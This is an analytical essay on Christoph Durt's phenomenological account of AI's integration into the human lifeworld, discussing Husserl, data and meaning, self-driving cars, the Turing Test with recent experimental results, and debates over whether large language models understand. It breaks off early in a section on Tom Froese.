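# Christoph Durt's Argument That AI Is Being Integrated into the Human Lifeworld

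## What Durt means by AI's integration into the lifeworld

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, the philosopher Christoph Durt (2022) argues that AI differs from other technology in its relation to the lifeworld, the world as people experience it and find it meaningful in everyday life. AI systems navigate and change that world in ways that make sense to the people who live in it, although the systems experience and understand nothing. Durt calls this integration into the lifeworld, and he means something stronger than the way a bicycle or a kettle becomes part of ordinary life through use. On his account, AI is neither merely a tool nor an artificial mind, and it need not simulate human intelligence. By "AI" he means computational systems, hardware and software together, whether or not they resemble people.

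Durt works in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. According to the Technical University of Munich, he studied philosophy, psychology and computational linguistics, and completed a doctorate in 2012 on Edmund Husserl's history of how scientists made nature mathematical. Durt's chapter grew out of a project of nearly the same name, with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin as principal investigator. According to the Parmenides Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and its Integration into the World of Human Meaning*, philosophers and information theorists were to work on shared examples, including autonomous driving. The project was small, with a planning grant of €129,500 for the year from April 2020, according to the VolkswagenStiftung's entry of the same title. The chapter came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. In *The Cambridge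 Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues placed it last in the part on foundations and summed up its thesis by saying that AI "is defined by its interrelational character".

### Husserl's lifeworld and its garb of ideas

Husserl (1859–1938), who founded phenomenology, developed the concept of the lifeworld in his last book, *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*. The lifeworld is the world people take for granted before they have any theory about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* gives the examples of cups to drink from, chairs to sit on and trees to shelter under. Husserl also gives the example of a market trader, who has no use for a scale that reads in micrograms when selling a kilogram of oranges, because the precision needed depends on what the people at the stall are doing.

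Husserl wanted to know how scientists came to treat the lifeworld as second-rate, and he traced this back to Galileo. Geometry already offered exact ways of handling shapes. Colours, sounds and warmth could not be measured directly, so physicists paired each with something that could, such as a tone with a vibration. The method succeeded so well that people began to "take for true being what is actually a method". They came to think that only measurable things were real and that the world of colours and sounds was a subjective illusion. In a passage that New Learning Online reprints in *Husserl on the Task of Science, in and of the Lifeworld*, Husserl compares the mathematics to clothing, saying that scientists measure the lifeworld for a "well-fitting garb of ideas". The better the mathematics fits, the easier it is to forget that it is a method.

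Husserl made these points without hostility to physics. He held that the physicist's world and the trader's are one world that appears in two ways, and that the physicist depends on the everyday world whenever she reads a dial or argues with a colleague. Some scientific ideas also gradually pass back into ordinary life and become part of what everyone takes for granted.

Husserl wrote that the lifeworld became "mathematized", and Durt adds that people today may say it becomes "digitized". He had already begun to work out this extension in *The Computation of Bodily, Embodied, and Virtual Reality* (Durt, 2020). Data are now the garb, and they can fit the lifeworld so closely that people mistake them for reality itself. Since people are also part of reality, it is then easy to think that data could capture a person as well.

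Durt also widens the concept. He says Husserl was mostly concerned with the universal structures of experience, whereas his own lifeworld includes culture, common sense and language, as well as the rules and laws that order everyday activities. This departs from Husserl less than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Husserl's lifeworld was already historical and cultural and included inherited traditions, though he did look for structures common to every possible lifeworld. Husserl held that the lifeworld keeps its essential structure whatever people do, a claim that Schnell and Dunger (2019), in *Digitalisierung der Lebenswelt*, find peculiar and open to dispute. Durt need not contradict Husserl when he writes that AI changes the lifeworld, because conventions and laws do change. But he does need conventions and laws to count as part of the lifeworld, because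 without them his main example, a stop sign, would be only a piece of painted metal.

### Neither an object nor a subject

Durt thinks most talk about AI relies on one of two conceptions, or on a muddled mixture of them. In the object conception, AI is a thing in the world, such as a tool or a machine, and people can assess its effects with the categories they already use for other technology. In the subject conception, AI is, or will become, a being that experiences and understands the world somewhat as a person does, with something like beliefs and desires.

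Durt accepts much of the object conception, including that AI is part of devices that people use for good and bad purposes. He also accepts the sophisticated version, on which tools are never neutral, because a tool suggests some uses and discourages others and so shapes how its user deals with the world. If "material object" covers data and software, he sees nothing false in calling AI a material object that people use in certain ways. But he thinks this leaves out what is interesting about AI. Unlike a nuclear power plant, which is also high technology, AI systems process data that mean something to people, and they often do things that would take consciousness and understanding if a human did them.

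Durt grants that the conception of AI as a subject at least tries to explain how a system can do what otherwise only humans and animals do. He objects to the inference people draw from this, that the system does it in the way humans and animals do, by experiencing and understanding. He traces the inference to two assumptions that are often held together, that software can have a mind and that brains are computers. He treats forecasts of superhuman AI as an extreme expression of the same view. His diagnosis, which is rather good, is that people who see AI as a subject have too little imagination rather than too much, because they cannot think of any other way for a thing to relate to the world.

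The idea that AI *simulates* a subject goes back to the field's founders. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Durt credits them with knowing the difference between understanding and a simulation of it, but he doubts their conjecture. Learning and intelligence may contain ambiguity and vagueness that no precise description removes, and nearly seventy years of effort had produced no computational account of them as a whole.

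His other reason concerns engineering and does not depend on that doubt. Machines work best when they use their own strengths, above all the ability to process enormous amounts of data quickly. A program that "recognizes" faces correlates patterns in data, and this counts as recognition only because engineers define the term by inputs and outputs, such as a picture and the name that goes with it. Small changes to a picture that would not trouble a person could make such programs fail, which suggested to him that they had been doing something other than recognizing faces. Even in social robotics, a close likeness to humans can backfire, because people find nearly human robots eerie.

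Durt wrote in 2022 that only a small part of AI research tries to give the appearance of human intelligence. That observation is now dated, because chatbots have become the AI that most people know. But his claim was that AI is not *necessarily* a simulation of human intelligence, and one successful system that works in an unhuman way is enough to establish that, even if most systems imitate people.

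### What 8,849 means

Durt holds that data connect AI to the world, since AI neither understands the world nor is merely located in it. He points out that people use the word "data" in two very different senses. In the syntactic sense, data are symbols at particular places in a computer's memory, which the computer can transform by rules. In the semantic sense, data are information about something. His example is the number 8,849, the approximate height of Mount Everest in metres.

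Inside a computer that number might be the string 10001010010001. A program can correctly add one to it, or compare it with the string for another mountain and put the larger one first, although nothing in the string marks it as a height, as metres or as related to a mountain. The same string could also represent a price in euros. It represents the height of Everest because surveyors measured the mountain, someone entered the result in a column with the right heading, and someone else can read the heading. Durt holds that data have semantic meaning only where someone who understands interprets them, and that no amount of computation constitutes such understanding.

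Durt says he wants "to build bridges rather than to dig trenches", though his point could easily sound like another argument about what computers cannot do. The program that sorts mountains by height shows how such bridges are possible. It gets the order right because symbols can mirror the structure of what they stand for. Rules that operate only on symbols can therefore produce results that are true of mountains, provided that people have set up the correspondence and maintain it.

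### A car, a stop sign and a pedestrian

Durt illustrates this integration with a diagram that has four parts: humans, AI, data (together with what he calls digital knowledge) and the lifeworld. Humans experience the lifeworld and understand meaning. The AI receives physical input from the lifeworld through sensors and may act on it physically through connected devices. Data represent or simulate things in the lifeworld, but Durt draws this connection with dotted lines because data do so only as part of the whole arrangement.

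Durt's recurring example is the self-driving car, which has to cope with stop signs and with pedestrians who want to cross. He only sketches it. The fuller version below follows the diagram and assumes a typical design for the car.

The car approaches a junction. Light from a red octagon falls on a camera, and the camera turns it into a grid of numbers. Other sensors deliver more numbers, for distances and speeds. Software runs the grid through a long series of arithmetic steps and puts out a label, which the engineers have chosen to call "stop sign", along with a score for how well the input fits. A tall patch near the kerb gets the label "pedestrian" and an estimate of where it will be in two seconds. A planning program combines the labels, positions and speeds and sends a signal to the brakes, and the car slows down. The woman at the kerb sees it slow, takes it that she can go, and steps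 into the road. (Some designs go from camera image to steering and braking without any labels in between, which makes no difference to the argument.)

A red octagon obliges drivers to stop because there is a traffic law, drivers have learned it, and everyone else at the junction counts on their having learned it. Neither the grid of numbers nor the paint contains this meaning. If a truck is carrying a stop sign to a building site, the sign is physically identical, but no human driver behind the truck stops for it. The woman's intention is even harder to read from data. Durt observes that road users neither follow strict rules nor behave at random. They act on their understanding of the situation, their aims and habits, and the local conventions, and what they do mostly makes sense to others who share the culture. The car has only data, such as where the woman is standing and how fast she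 is moving.

People contributed to the exchange well before the woman at the kerb did. Some wrote the traffic rules. Others labelled the stop signs in the pictures used to train the software, or drove the cars whose recordings it learned to copy. Imitation learning, in which a system learns from examples of human behaviour, was one of the methods that the Parmenides Foundation project set out to study. Because of these people's work, the label corresponds to stop signs and not merely to a certain distribution of red pixels. The woman then completes the exchange by taking the braking as a sign that the car is giving way, though the car understands nothing of the exchange. In Durt's terms, the car has navigated the lifeworld and also changed it, since the crossing now looks safe to her.

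To deal sensibly with signs and pedestrians, the car has to get from data to meaning, and more data processing will not get it there. Durt answers that this looks like an impasse only when the car is considered alone, because the wider system of humans, AI, data and lifeworld bridges the gap. He attributes understanding to the people in this system, not to the system as a whole. He also insists that the gap remains after it is bridged, as a river remains under a bridge, and that bridges are compromises that restrict whoever crosses them. The data represent the junction but never fully capture it as the woman experiences it.

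This account persuasively explains where the meaning comes from, but it helps less in judging how good a particular bridge is. The diagram would be the same for a car that stops where it should and one that brakes behind every truck with a sign on it.

### Did earlier technologies work on meaning?

Durt claims that AI operates on meaningful aspects of the world and transforms them in meaningful ways, and that "no other technology in the history of humanity has done so". An obvious opponent of this claim is Don Ihde, the American philosopher who founded postphenomenology, which studies how technologies shape the relation between people and their world. Ihde's 1990 book was called *Technology and the Lifeworld*.

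Ihde thinks all tools do something of this sort. *Homo faber Revisited* (Ihde and Malafouris 2018), which brings postphenomenology together with archaeology, argues that people make things and that these things change how people experience and make sense of the world. Its examples include wheels, houses, signs, maps, letters and documents. Ihde also holds that people relate to some technologies differently from how they relate to a hammer. *Tekniklerin Fenomenolojisi*, a Turkish translation of part of Ihde's 1990 book, describes several kinds of relation, including hermeneutic relations, in which a person reads the world off a device such as a thermometer, and alterity relations, in which a person deals with a device as if it were another someone. The alterity relation sounds a lot like the example of the woman and the car.

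Writing is probably the hardest case for Durt. Schnell and Dunger recall Jacques Derrida's argument that writing detaches meaning from the speaker, so that it can become objective and pass down the generations without being tied to a particular lifeworld. It is hard to think of a technology that has altered human meaning more. They also report Hans Blumenberg's correction of Husserl, that technology drains meaning from the lifeworld but also regulates it and produces new things that people take for granted. Durt himself lists television and the Internet among technologies that "aim at changing meaning and experience", but says they will merely "look primitive" next to the active and fine-grained adaptation of future AI. That is a claim about a future difference in degree, which fits poorly with "no other technology".

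Durt thinks the theories of Ihde and Malafouris are a step in the right direction, since nobody can understand a technology apart from its use, but that they do not go far enough, because AI systems also "actively relate to the world". He does not develop this objection in detail, but the car example helps explain it. A letter's text is the same for whoever opens it, and a television programme does not change when a viewer frowns. The car responds from moment to moment to the sign and to what the woman does, and it can do so while its only passenger is asleep and nobody is using it to perceive her or signal to her. A theory that starts from a person dealing with the world *through* a thing has some trouble describing this.

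The claim distinguishes AI well from writing and broadcasting, provided that "operating on meaning" requires a machine to take in something meaningful and respond to it case by case. It distinguishes AI less well from simpler machines. In 1890 the United States counted its census with Herman Hollerith's electric tabulators, which registered holes in cards that stood for people's age, sex and occupation. The tabulators understood nothing, the clerks and officials supplied the meaning, and the output depended on the input. This was data processing inside a wider system, as in the diagram, more than half a century before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. But the tabulators could not deal with a street full of people as it changes, and the case for AI's novelty has to rest on how much that capacity adds.

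## The Turing Test and the part played by the human evaluator

Durt traces the habit of comparing AI directly with humans back to the Turing Test, the best-known proposal for finding out whether a machine is intelligent. He thinks the test looks simple only because the human evaluator does most of the difficult work and the machine gets the credit for it.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game, because he thought it absurd to answer the question from the ordinary use of the words, as if by a Gallup poll. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. If asked about his hair, for example, the man might reply that it is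 shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that the players' voices don't reveal who they are. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

In the best-known version of the Turing test, which Durt discusses, a machine and a human both try to pass as human, and the machine succeeds if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. People often misread Turing as requiring the machine to fool 30% of interrogators after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of how well AI can imitate particular people, notes that these figures belong to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

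### What the evaluator contributes

Durt finds Turing's word "interrogator" too narrow. The rules don't limit the exchange to questions and answers, so the interrogator is also a conversation partner, a reader and interpreter of texts, and finally a judge. Durt calls this person the evaluator. The conversation can turn to any topic, and the participants can change its unwritten rules as they talk. An evaluator with some empathy will also pick up moods. All this comes so naturally to people that it is easy to overlook how much Turing asks of the evaluator. On Durt's account, Turing avoided having to say what thinking is by leaving that problem to the evaluator.

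Durt then separates two senses of "intelligent". The word can describe what someone does when she understands a problem and solves it, or it can describe the solution alone. A pupil who copies from the teacher's manual hands in intelligent solutions, though nobody would call the copying intelligent in the same sense. Durt objects that the evaluator sees only solutions, yet Turing's design encourages her to infer an act of understanding behind them. He concludes that the test can be only a pragmatic criterion, not a proof.

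In an invented exchange, the evaluator types that her neighbour has returned her ladder after eight months with a rung missing, and asks what she should say to him. A reply from one of the rooms advises her to thank him and ask whether he is keeping the rung as a deposit.

The evaluator's question assumes, among other things, that eight months is too long and that she will have to go on living next door to the man. Suppose the reply came from the machine, which turned her string of characters into numbers, performed many calculations, and sent back another string. She reads this string as a joke and as fairly good advice because she knows that borrowers sometimes leave a deposit but do not usually take one, and that a mild joke can carry a complaint without starting a quarrel. She thinks that only somebody with a sense of humour could have written it, so she picks the machine as the human.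 But the line could have come from an old joke book, and she cannot check. On Durt's view, she has supplied the meaning herself and then credited it to the machine.

The evaluator would, however, do exactly the same with a reply from the human. A letter from a friend is also only ink until somebody reads it, yet the friend understood it. So the reader's contribution cannot by itself show that the writer understood nothing. Durt partly concedes this when he says that the setup makes it irrelevant whether even the human understood the texts. His analysis of the evaluator establishes that the test cannot settle who understood what. People also wrote the teacher's manual and the joke book, and they may have put understanding into those texts long before the machine received them. Durt concentrates on the reader in his treatment of the test and says little about these writers.

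### The premise about computation

Durt can say that the machine did *not* understand the joke only with his separate premise that no amount of computation constitutes understanding. He does not argue for this premise at length and relies on earlier philosophers and researchers.

In 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged to the size of a mill. He argued that anyone who walked around inside would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room, knowing no Chinese, while people outside passed in questions written in Chinese. By following an English rulebook for matching one set of shapes with another, he could pass back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. He concluded that computers "have syntax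 but no semantics".

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument a newer form in 2020. Durt, the cognitive scientist Tom Froese and the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs summarised it in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (2023). Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them. Those purposes concern things outside language, so a system trained only on the form of language has nothing from which to learn the relation.

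These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Leibniz's mill argument, if it proves anything, applies to every mechanism, including the brain, since a brain the size of a mill would look no more perceptive from the inside. Searle thought that brains are machines of a kind and that they do understand, because of their biology. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained on text alone, so it does not cover a car with cameras. Durt's conclusion is about all computation, in robots as well as chatbots, and of these sources only Searle supports a conclusion that broad. Durt's premise is therefore about as secure as Searle's Chinese Room argument, which people who think that minds are a matter of functional organisation have rejected from the start. They can still accept Durt's point about the evaluator, that the test cannot show who understood, because it does not depend on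 Searle.

Durt allows that computation could model understanding and produce behaviour that looks just like it, so a machine that passes the Turing Test would not refute him.

### Why this is not the systems reply

Searle's critics answered early on that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes the man, the rulebook and the paper he works on. This became known as the systems reply. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the symbols meant.

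Like defenders of the systems reply, Durt says that people have looked for understanding in the wrong place and should look at the wider system. But he attributes the understanding to people in the system rather than to the whole, and he includes the Chinese speakers outside the room who write the questions and read the answers. They understand Chinese in the ordinary way, so nothing new has to emerge from the combination of man, paper and rules. Searle's answer to the systems reply, that the man could memorise the rulebook, does not refute this view either, because the Chinese speakers would still be outside him.

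### Does Durt rely on the same judgement as Turing?

Durt calls AI systems intelligent because they "navigate and change the lifeworld in ways that make sense to humans". But humans must judge what makes sense to them, so he seems very much to be bringing back the human evaluator he criticizes.

Durt does not discuss this objection, but his own distinction best answers it and shows that he is not inconsistent. He calls AI intelligent only in the sense in which a solution can be intelligent, and he infers nothing from this about understanding. His argument also does not require anyone to mistake the machine for a person. A self-driving car can make sense to a pedestrian at the kerb even though it is obviously a car.

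It also puts Durt closer to Turing than he seems to think. A few days after Durt's chapter came out, Diane Proudfoot (2022) argued in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that Turing deliberately made the human judge central. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that the extent to which people regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's properties. He added that people feel little temptation to see intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence as a response-dependent concept, which means that how something strikes people is part of what the concept means. Some philosophers think the same of colour or beauty. On this reading, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game.

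*The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes three readings of Turing, including Proudfoot's. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, success in the game is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking brain. Durt's complaint that the evaluator's contribution is "hidden in plain sight" is most damaging to the behaviourist reading, which gives the evaluator's understanding no official role. The complaint loses much of its force against Proudfoot's reading, which does not hide that contribution. Durt would still disagree with Proudfoot's reading about whether appearing intelligent to an interrogator is enough for *thinking*.

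Even if Durt's criterion is consistent, it has a weakness, because he does not say which humans a system's behaviour must make sense to, or how often. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot with a few simple rules, and people found its replies made sense. Presumably Durt would answer that navigating the lifeworld takes more than a sensible reply. But he does not say how much more, whereas Turing described a procedure that people could carry out.

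### From "much exaggerated" to a pass

Durt wrote in 2022 that it was "much exaggerated" to claim that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was close to passing the Turing Test. He thought text made by predicting probable words would sound like someone who has not been listening and rambles on about any trigger word. He made exceptions for a test with a very short time limit and for an evaluator lacking in intelligence, understanding or judgement.

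A year later, by contrast, Durt and his colleagues wrote that humanity might just have gone through a historic moment, because people had seen the Turing test passed in some form, "unplanned and in the wild". They were referring to the growing number of people, some of them experts, who believed that language models understood or felt something. One was a Google employee who had come to think that the company's model LaMDA was sentient. Durt and his colleagues also expected a model to pass soon under certain experimental conditions. The Google case was not strictly an imitation game, because the employee knew that LaMDA was software and nobody had asked him to choose between it and a person. It shows how readily people who evaluate a text see a mind behind it.

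*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models passed the test. People chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then decided which was the human. The fuller account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), covers 1,023 five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and a later run of 396 fifteen-minute games. Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention, since interrogators who were merely guessing would take the machine for the human half the time.

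| Machine | Taken for the human, 5-minute games | Taken for the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Durt was probably right about GPT-3. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90% of the time. His wider doubts about text prediction have held up less well. He had suggested that human failings such as mistakes and tiredness might be hard for machines to fake, but Bergen told UC San Diego's news service that the models won by making mistakes as a human would (*AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*).

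The exception for short tests no longer helps much. Tripling the time did not enable interrogators to identify the human, and Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit at all. Their participants played in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026, in games of 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had expected the model to fail, because it had presumably seen far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the experiment could have missed some real skill in the judges, but they were far from reliable. The use of a persona does not help Durt's argument much either. One could say that people in San Diego had told the machine how to seem human, but in Finland the model wrote its own role instructions from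 the description that the human players received, and the researchers added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

The test is harder for machines in speech than in text. Turing proposed a teleprinter to keep voices out of the game. In the spoken version in *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were correct about 73% of the time.

Durt's other exception, for poor evaluators, is more interesting. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked whether people fail to spot the machine because its texts are indistinguishable from human ones or because they miss a real difference. More than 3,800 people read short stories about topics such as irony and deception, each with one human and one AI-written response, and had to tell the responses apart. They did better than chance, but less well with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. On a scale where zero means guessing,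 their score for finding the AI's response fell from 1.36 to 0.77, and for finding the human's from 1.10 to 0.27. GPT-5 itself, as a judge, scored above 2. A simple statistical model that used features such as typos, length and punctuation also separated GPT-5's responses from the human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so the texts did differ and people mostly overlooked the difference.

This supports Durt's remark that the test tests the human as much as the machine. But if every pass can be attributed to a weak evaluator, his scepticism about machines passing becomes very hard to test. Jones and Bergen found no consistent evidence that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were better judges. They did not specifically recruit experts, who might do better.

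The experiments also count against Durt's claim that the evaluator will believe a human wrote a text only when it appears to express an understanding of its meaning. The judges in San Diego most often gave reasons to do with style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude, and one of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that it did not know something. The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer, and those who relied on linguistic cues were wrong more often than right. Understanding a text is a different task from telling who wrote it, and a statistical model that understands nothing can be better at the second. The two tasks are easy to confuse in Durt's account because his evaluator does both.

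Durt, Froese and Fuchs concluded in 2023 that passing some version of the Turing test would explain "nothing". That holds up well as a claim about how the machine produces its texts, since GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is compatible with any account of what goes on inside it. The result is evidence about people, though. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the real human, which would make no sense if the test measured humanity directly. Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of an AI.

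### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test without conversation, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Durt likes that this test makes the relation to the lifeworld explicit, because the machine has to cope with a real kitchen. But he thinks that making coffee is much simpler than open-ended conversation, and that a robot might manage it by finding its way around physical objects, with little grasp of the wider world of customs and expectations. He objects mainly that Wozniak, like Turing, still measures AI directly against human abilities.

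In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots putting dishes in the sink and wiping up spills in homes that were not in their training data, though they still made mistakes. The robots had learned from data that included recordings of robots working in other people's homes. This fits Durt's suspicion that a machine can do household tasks without being at home in the household.

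## Large language models and the dispute over whether they understand

In 2022 Durt wrote that AI systems had "obvious troubles" with meaning, reasoning and common-sense knowledge, a list he took from a 2018 New York Times article. He also wrote that predicting text is not enough for a genuine conversation. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have made both remarks outdated. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict how it continues. The models of 2026 still make mistakes, including silly ones, but they reason well and show common sense on most everyday matters. The judges in the Finnish Turing Test could not reliably tell an LLM from a human. One can still defend the remark about conversation as literally true, because developers train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text, often on people's ratings of its answers. But Durt did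 not suggest in 2022 that such additions would be enough.

The rest of his argument, about data and the people who give them meaning, does not depend on these remarks, because he had already allowed for machines that behave as if they understood. But the chapter does not explain how a fluent chatbot without understanding could correctly answer a question about a neighbour and a borrowed ladder when nobody had labelled the right answers. The self-driving car is an easier case, because it is fairly clear how people connected its data to meaning: they labelled the stop signs.

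The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued for decades that a computer could store millions of facts and still be unable to pick out the relevant ones. Someone carrying a cake home in the rain, for example, needs to think about the cardboard box getting wet but not about the price of flour. In 2023, Durt, Froese and Fuchs conceded that GPT-3 often produced text that seemed to show this sense of relevance, and they saw no reason to doubt that later models would do better. They recognised that anyone who holds, as Dreyfus did, that intelligent behaviour requires understanding has to treat a model's success as evidence that it understands, but they rejected that requirement.

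### The glove and the collage

Durt, Froese and Fuchs begin their explanation with how people speak. Someone who starts a sentence often has only a rough idea of where it is going. The first words narrow down what can follow, and the next ones come from habits of phrasing shared by everyone who speaks the language, without any search through a mental dictionary. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished the shared system, *langue*, from actual speech, *parole*. Durt, Froese and Fuchs picture *langue* as a glove that has been shaped by the movements of many hands and now guides each new hand that slips into it. They compare producing a text, whether by a person or a machine, to making a collage, in which someone cuts pieces out of earlier works and arranges them into a picture that may well be new.

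An LLM recombines existing text by statistics alone. To see how well GPT-3 could imitate a personal report, the three researchers gave it a question from a Covid survey about whether people had had experiences that seemed strange or unfamiliar. The output described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, unlike anything the supposed respondent had known before. There was no respondent to feel this, but many people have been anxious and have written about it, and their feelings influenced how they combined words. The statistics of their texts preserve some of that influence, so a recombination of the words can make sense to a reader who knows what anxiety is like.

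The same account applies to LaMDA, the Google model that an employee took to be sentient. Its output included a confession of a deep fear of being switched off, supposedly never spoken aloud before. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL pleads in much the same way while an astronaut shuts it down, and people have quoted the scene ever since. The model had combined a cliché about computers with a cliché about confessions. The collage also helps explain why an LLM's false statements often sound plausible, since they consist of the same familiar pieces as the true ones.

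LaMDA's confession is an easy case, though, because anyone can guess where the pieces came from. When an answer is both new and correct, calling it "recombination" describes its material but does not explain how the right pieces ended up in the right order. A winning game of chess also consists of familiar moves, but that does not explain the win. Durt and his colleagues think that people make collages too, and that it can be hard to tell from a collage whether a creative or a mechanical process produced it. The comparison to a collage therefore shows how a model could do without understanding, but it cannot establish that a model lacks it.

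### Context, co-text and the shehnai

Durt gave a more exact account in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* (2025). Co-text is the text that surrounds a word. Context includes the co-text and everything else that helps people understand the word, such as who is speaking, what they want, what has just happened and what people in their culture take for granted. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or a sneer, and often only the situation shows which is meant. An LLM computes numerical relations between words or parts of words, so Durt holds that it works with co-text alone. He thinks people who say that it "understands context" are mistaking co-text for the whole of context.

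Durt tests the distinction on an argument by Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford. Someone who has held a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and hearing one played would add to it. But Manning points out that someone who has only been told it is like a traditional Indian oboe has also learned some of the meaning, because they now connect the word to India, reeds and playing music. Manning thinks that understanding meaning consists in understanding networks of such connections between linguistic forms. Language models learn these networks, so he has no doubt that they learn meanings.

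Durt grants that nobody knows everything about the word "shehnai" and that people with partial knowledge can use it correctly. He also grants that comparing a shehnai to an oboe teaches something, but only to a person who already knows what an oboe is, or at least what it is to blow into something and make a sound. If she knew only how often "shehnai" occurs near certain other words, and understood none of those words either, she could perhaps learn to complete sentences about shehnais. Durt thinks she would know what a shehnai is about as well as a person who knows no Chinese would understand a Chinese book after learning every relation between its characters. Manning's definition refers to *understanding* a network, and showing that a model contains the network does not show that the model understands it.

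A child, by contrast, may learn "cat" from a single example. The furry animal is already part of her world, and she knows something about what adults are doing when they name things.

This is a good reply to Manning, whose example assumes a person who already understands plenty before the lesson starts. Relations between words can add to what she understands. Durt also claims that a system that understands nothing to begin with will still understand nothing however many relations it computes, which is harder to establish. He supports this claim with the Chinese book, which relies on the same kind of intuition as Searle's Chinese Room. People form that intuition by imagining a reader who could never hold in mind more than a tiny fraction of the relations that a model computes.

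Durt denies that LLMs understand, but he also rejects "stochastic parrots", the best-known slogan of those who agree with him. Emily Bender and her colleagues gave language models this name in 2021 because the models string together bits of text by probability without any reference to meaning. Durt objects that mere repetition could not produce a fitting answer to a new question. He traces the slogan to the theory that words get their meaning by standing for things in the world, which implies that a system without access to those things would have only meaningless symbols. But people also use words to apologise, haggle and say good night, and the things they talk about already have a place in their shared life. Patterns in how people write therefore reflect much more of the world than a list of names would.

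*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions determine what an expression means and that LLMs lack the attitudes this requires. Durt is less sceptical, holding that the text is meaningful to the people who read it. He thinks work on co-text can go remarkably far in making up for the context that a model lacks, especially when a human interprets the result. In their *Introduction* to the journal issue in which his article appeared, Durt and Krämer suggest that "understanding" may be the wrong concept. This position is harder to hold because Durt's article repeatedly says that LLMs don't understand.

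### Is form separate from meaning?

In 2022 Durt sharply separated syntax from meaning and cited Bender and Koller in support. A year later he and his co-authors criticised Bender and Koller for making the same separation. They argued that if form and meaning were wholly separate, it would be very surprising that computation on form yields text with new and relevant meaning. They wrote that they drew no "exclusive distinction" between form and meaning.

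Durt's 2025 article removes most of the tension between the two claims, because they are about different things. One concerns language, in which co-text and context are interwoven, so written patterns carry traces of how people live and make sense of things. The other concerns whether a machine that processes those patterns understands them. When a shehnai is recorded on a gramophone record, its sound shapes the groove, so a machine that follows the groove can play the music without hearing it. Similarly, the form of a text can be full of meaning while the system that transforms it understands none of it.

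The works still differ in their reasons for denying that LLMs understand. In 2023 Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued that patterns in human language use better explain what LLMs do. This is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could overturn it. In 2025 Durt argued that a machine that only processes numbers cannot learn what they represent, returning to the in-principle claim of 2022.

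### Froese's dilemma

Froese has since moved the other way. He works in enactive cognitive science, whose adherents hold that a living being finds its world meaningful because it has to keep itself alive. They call this sense-making. On this view, sugar matters to a bacterium, which swims towards it, in a way that nothing matters to a thermostat. Many enactivists concluded that a machine to which nothing matters could never use language competently.

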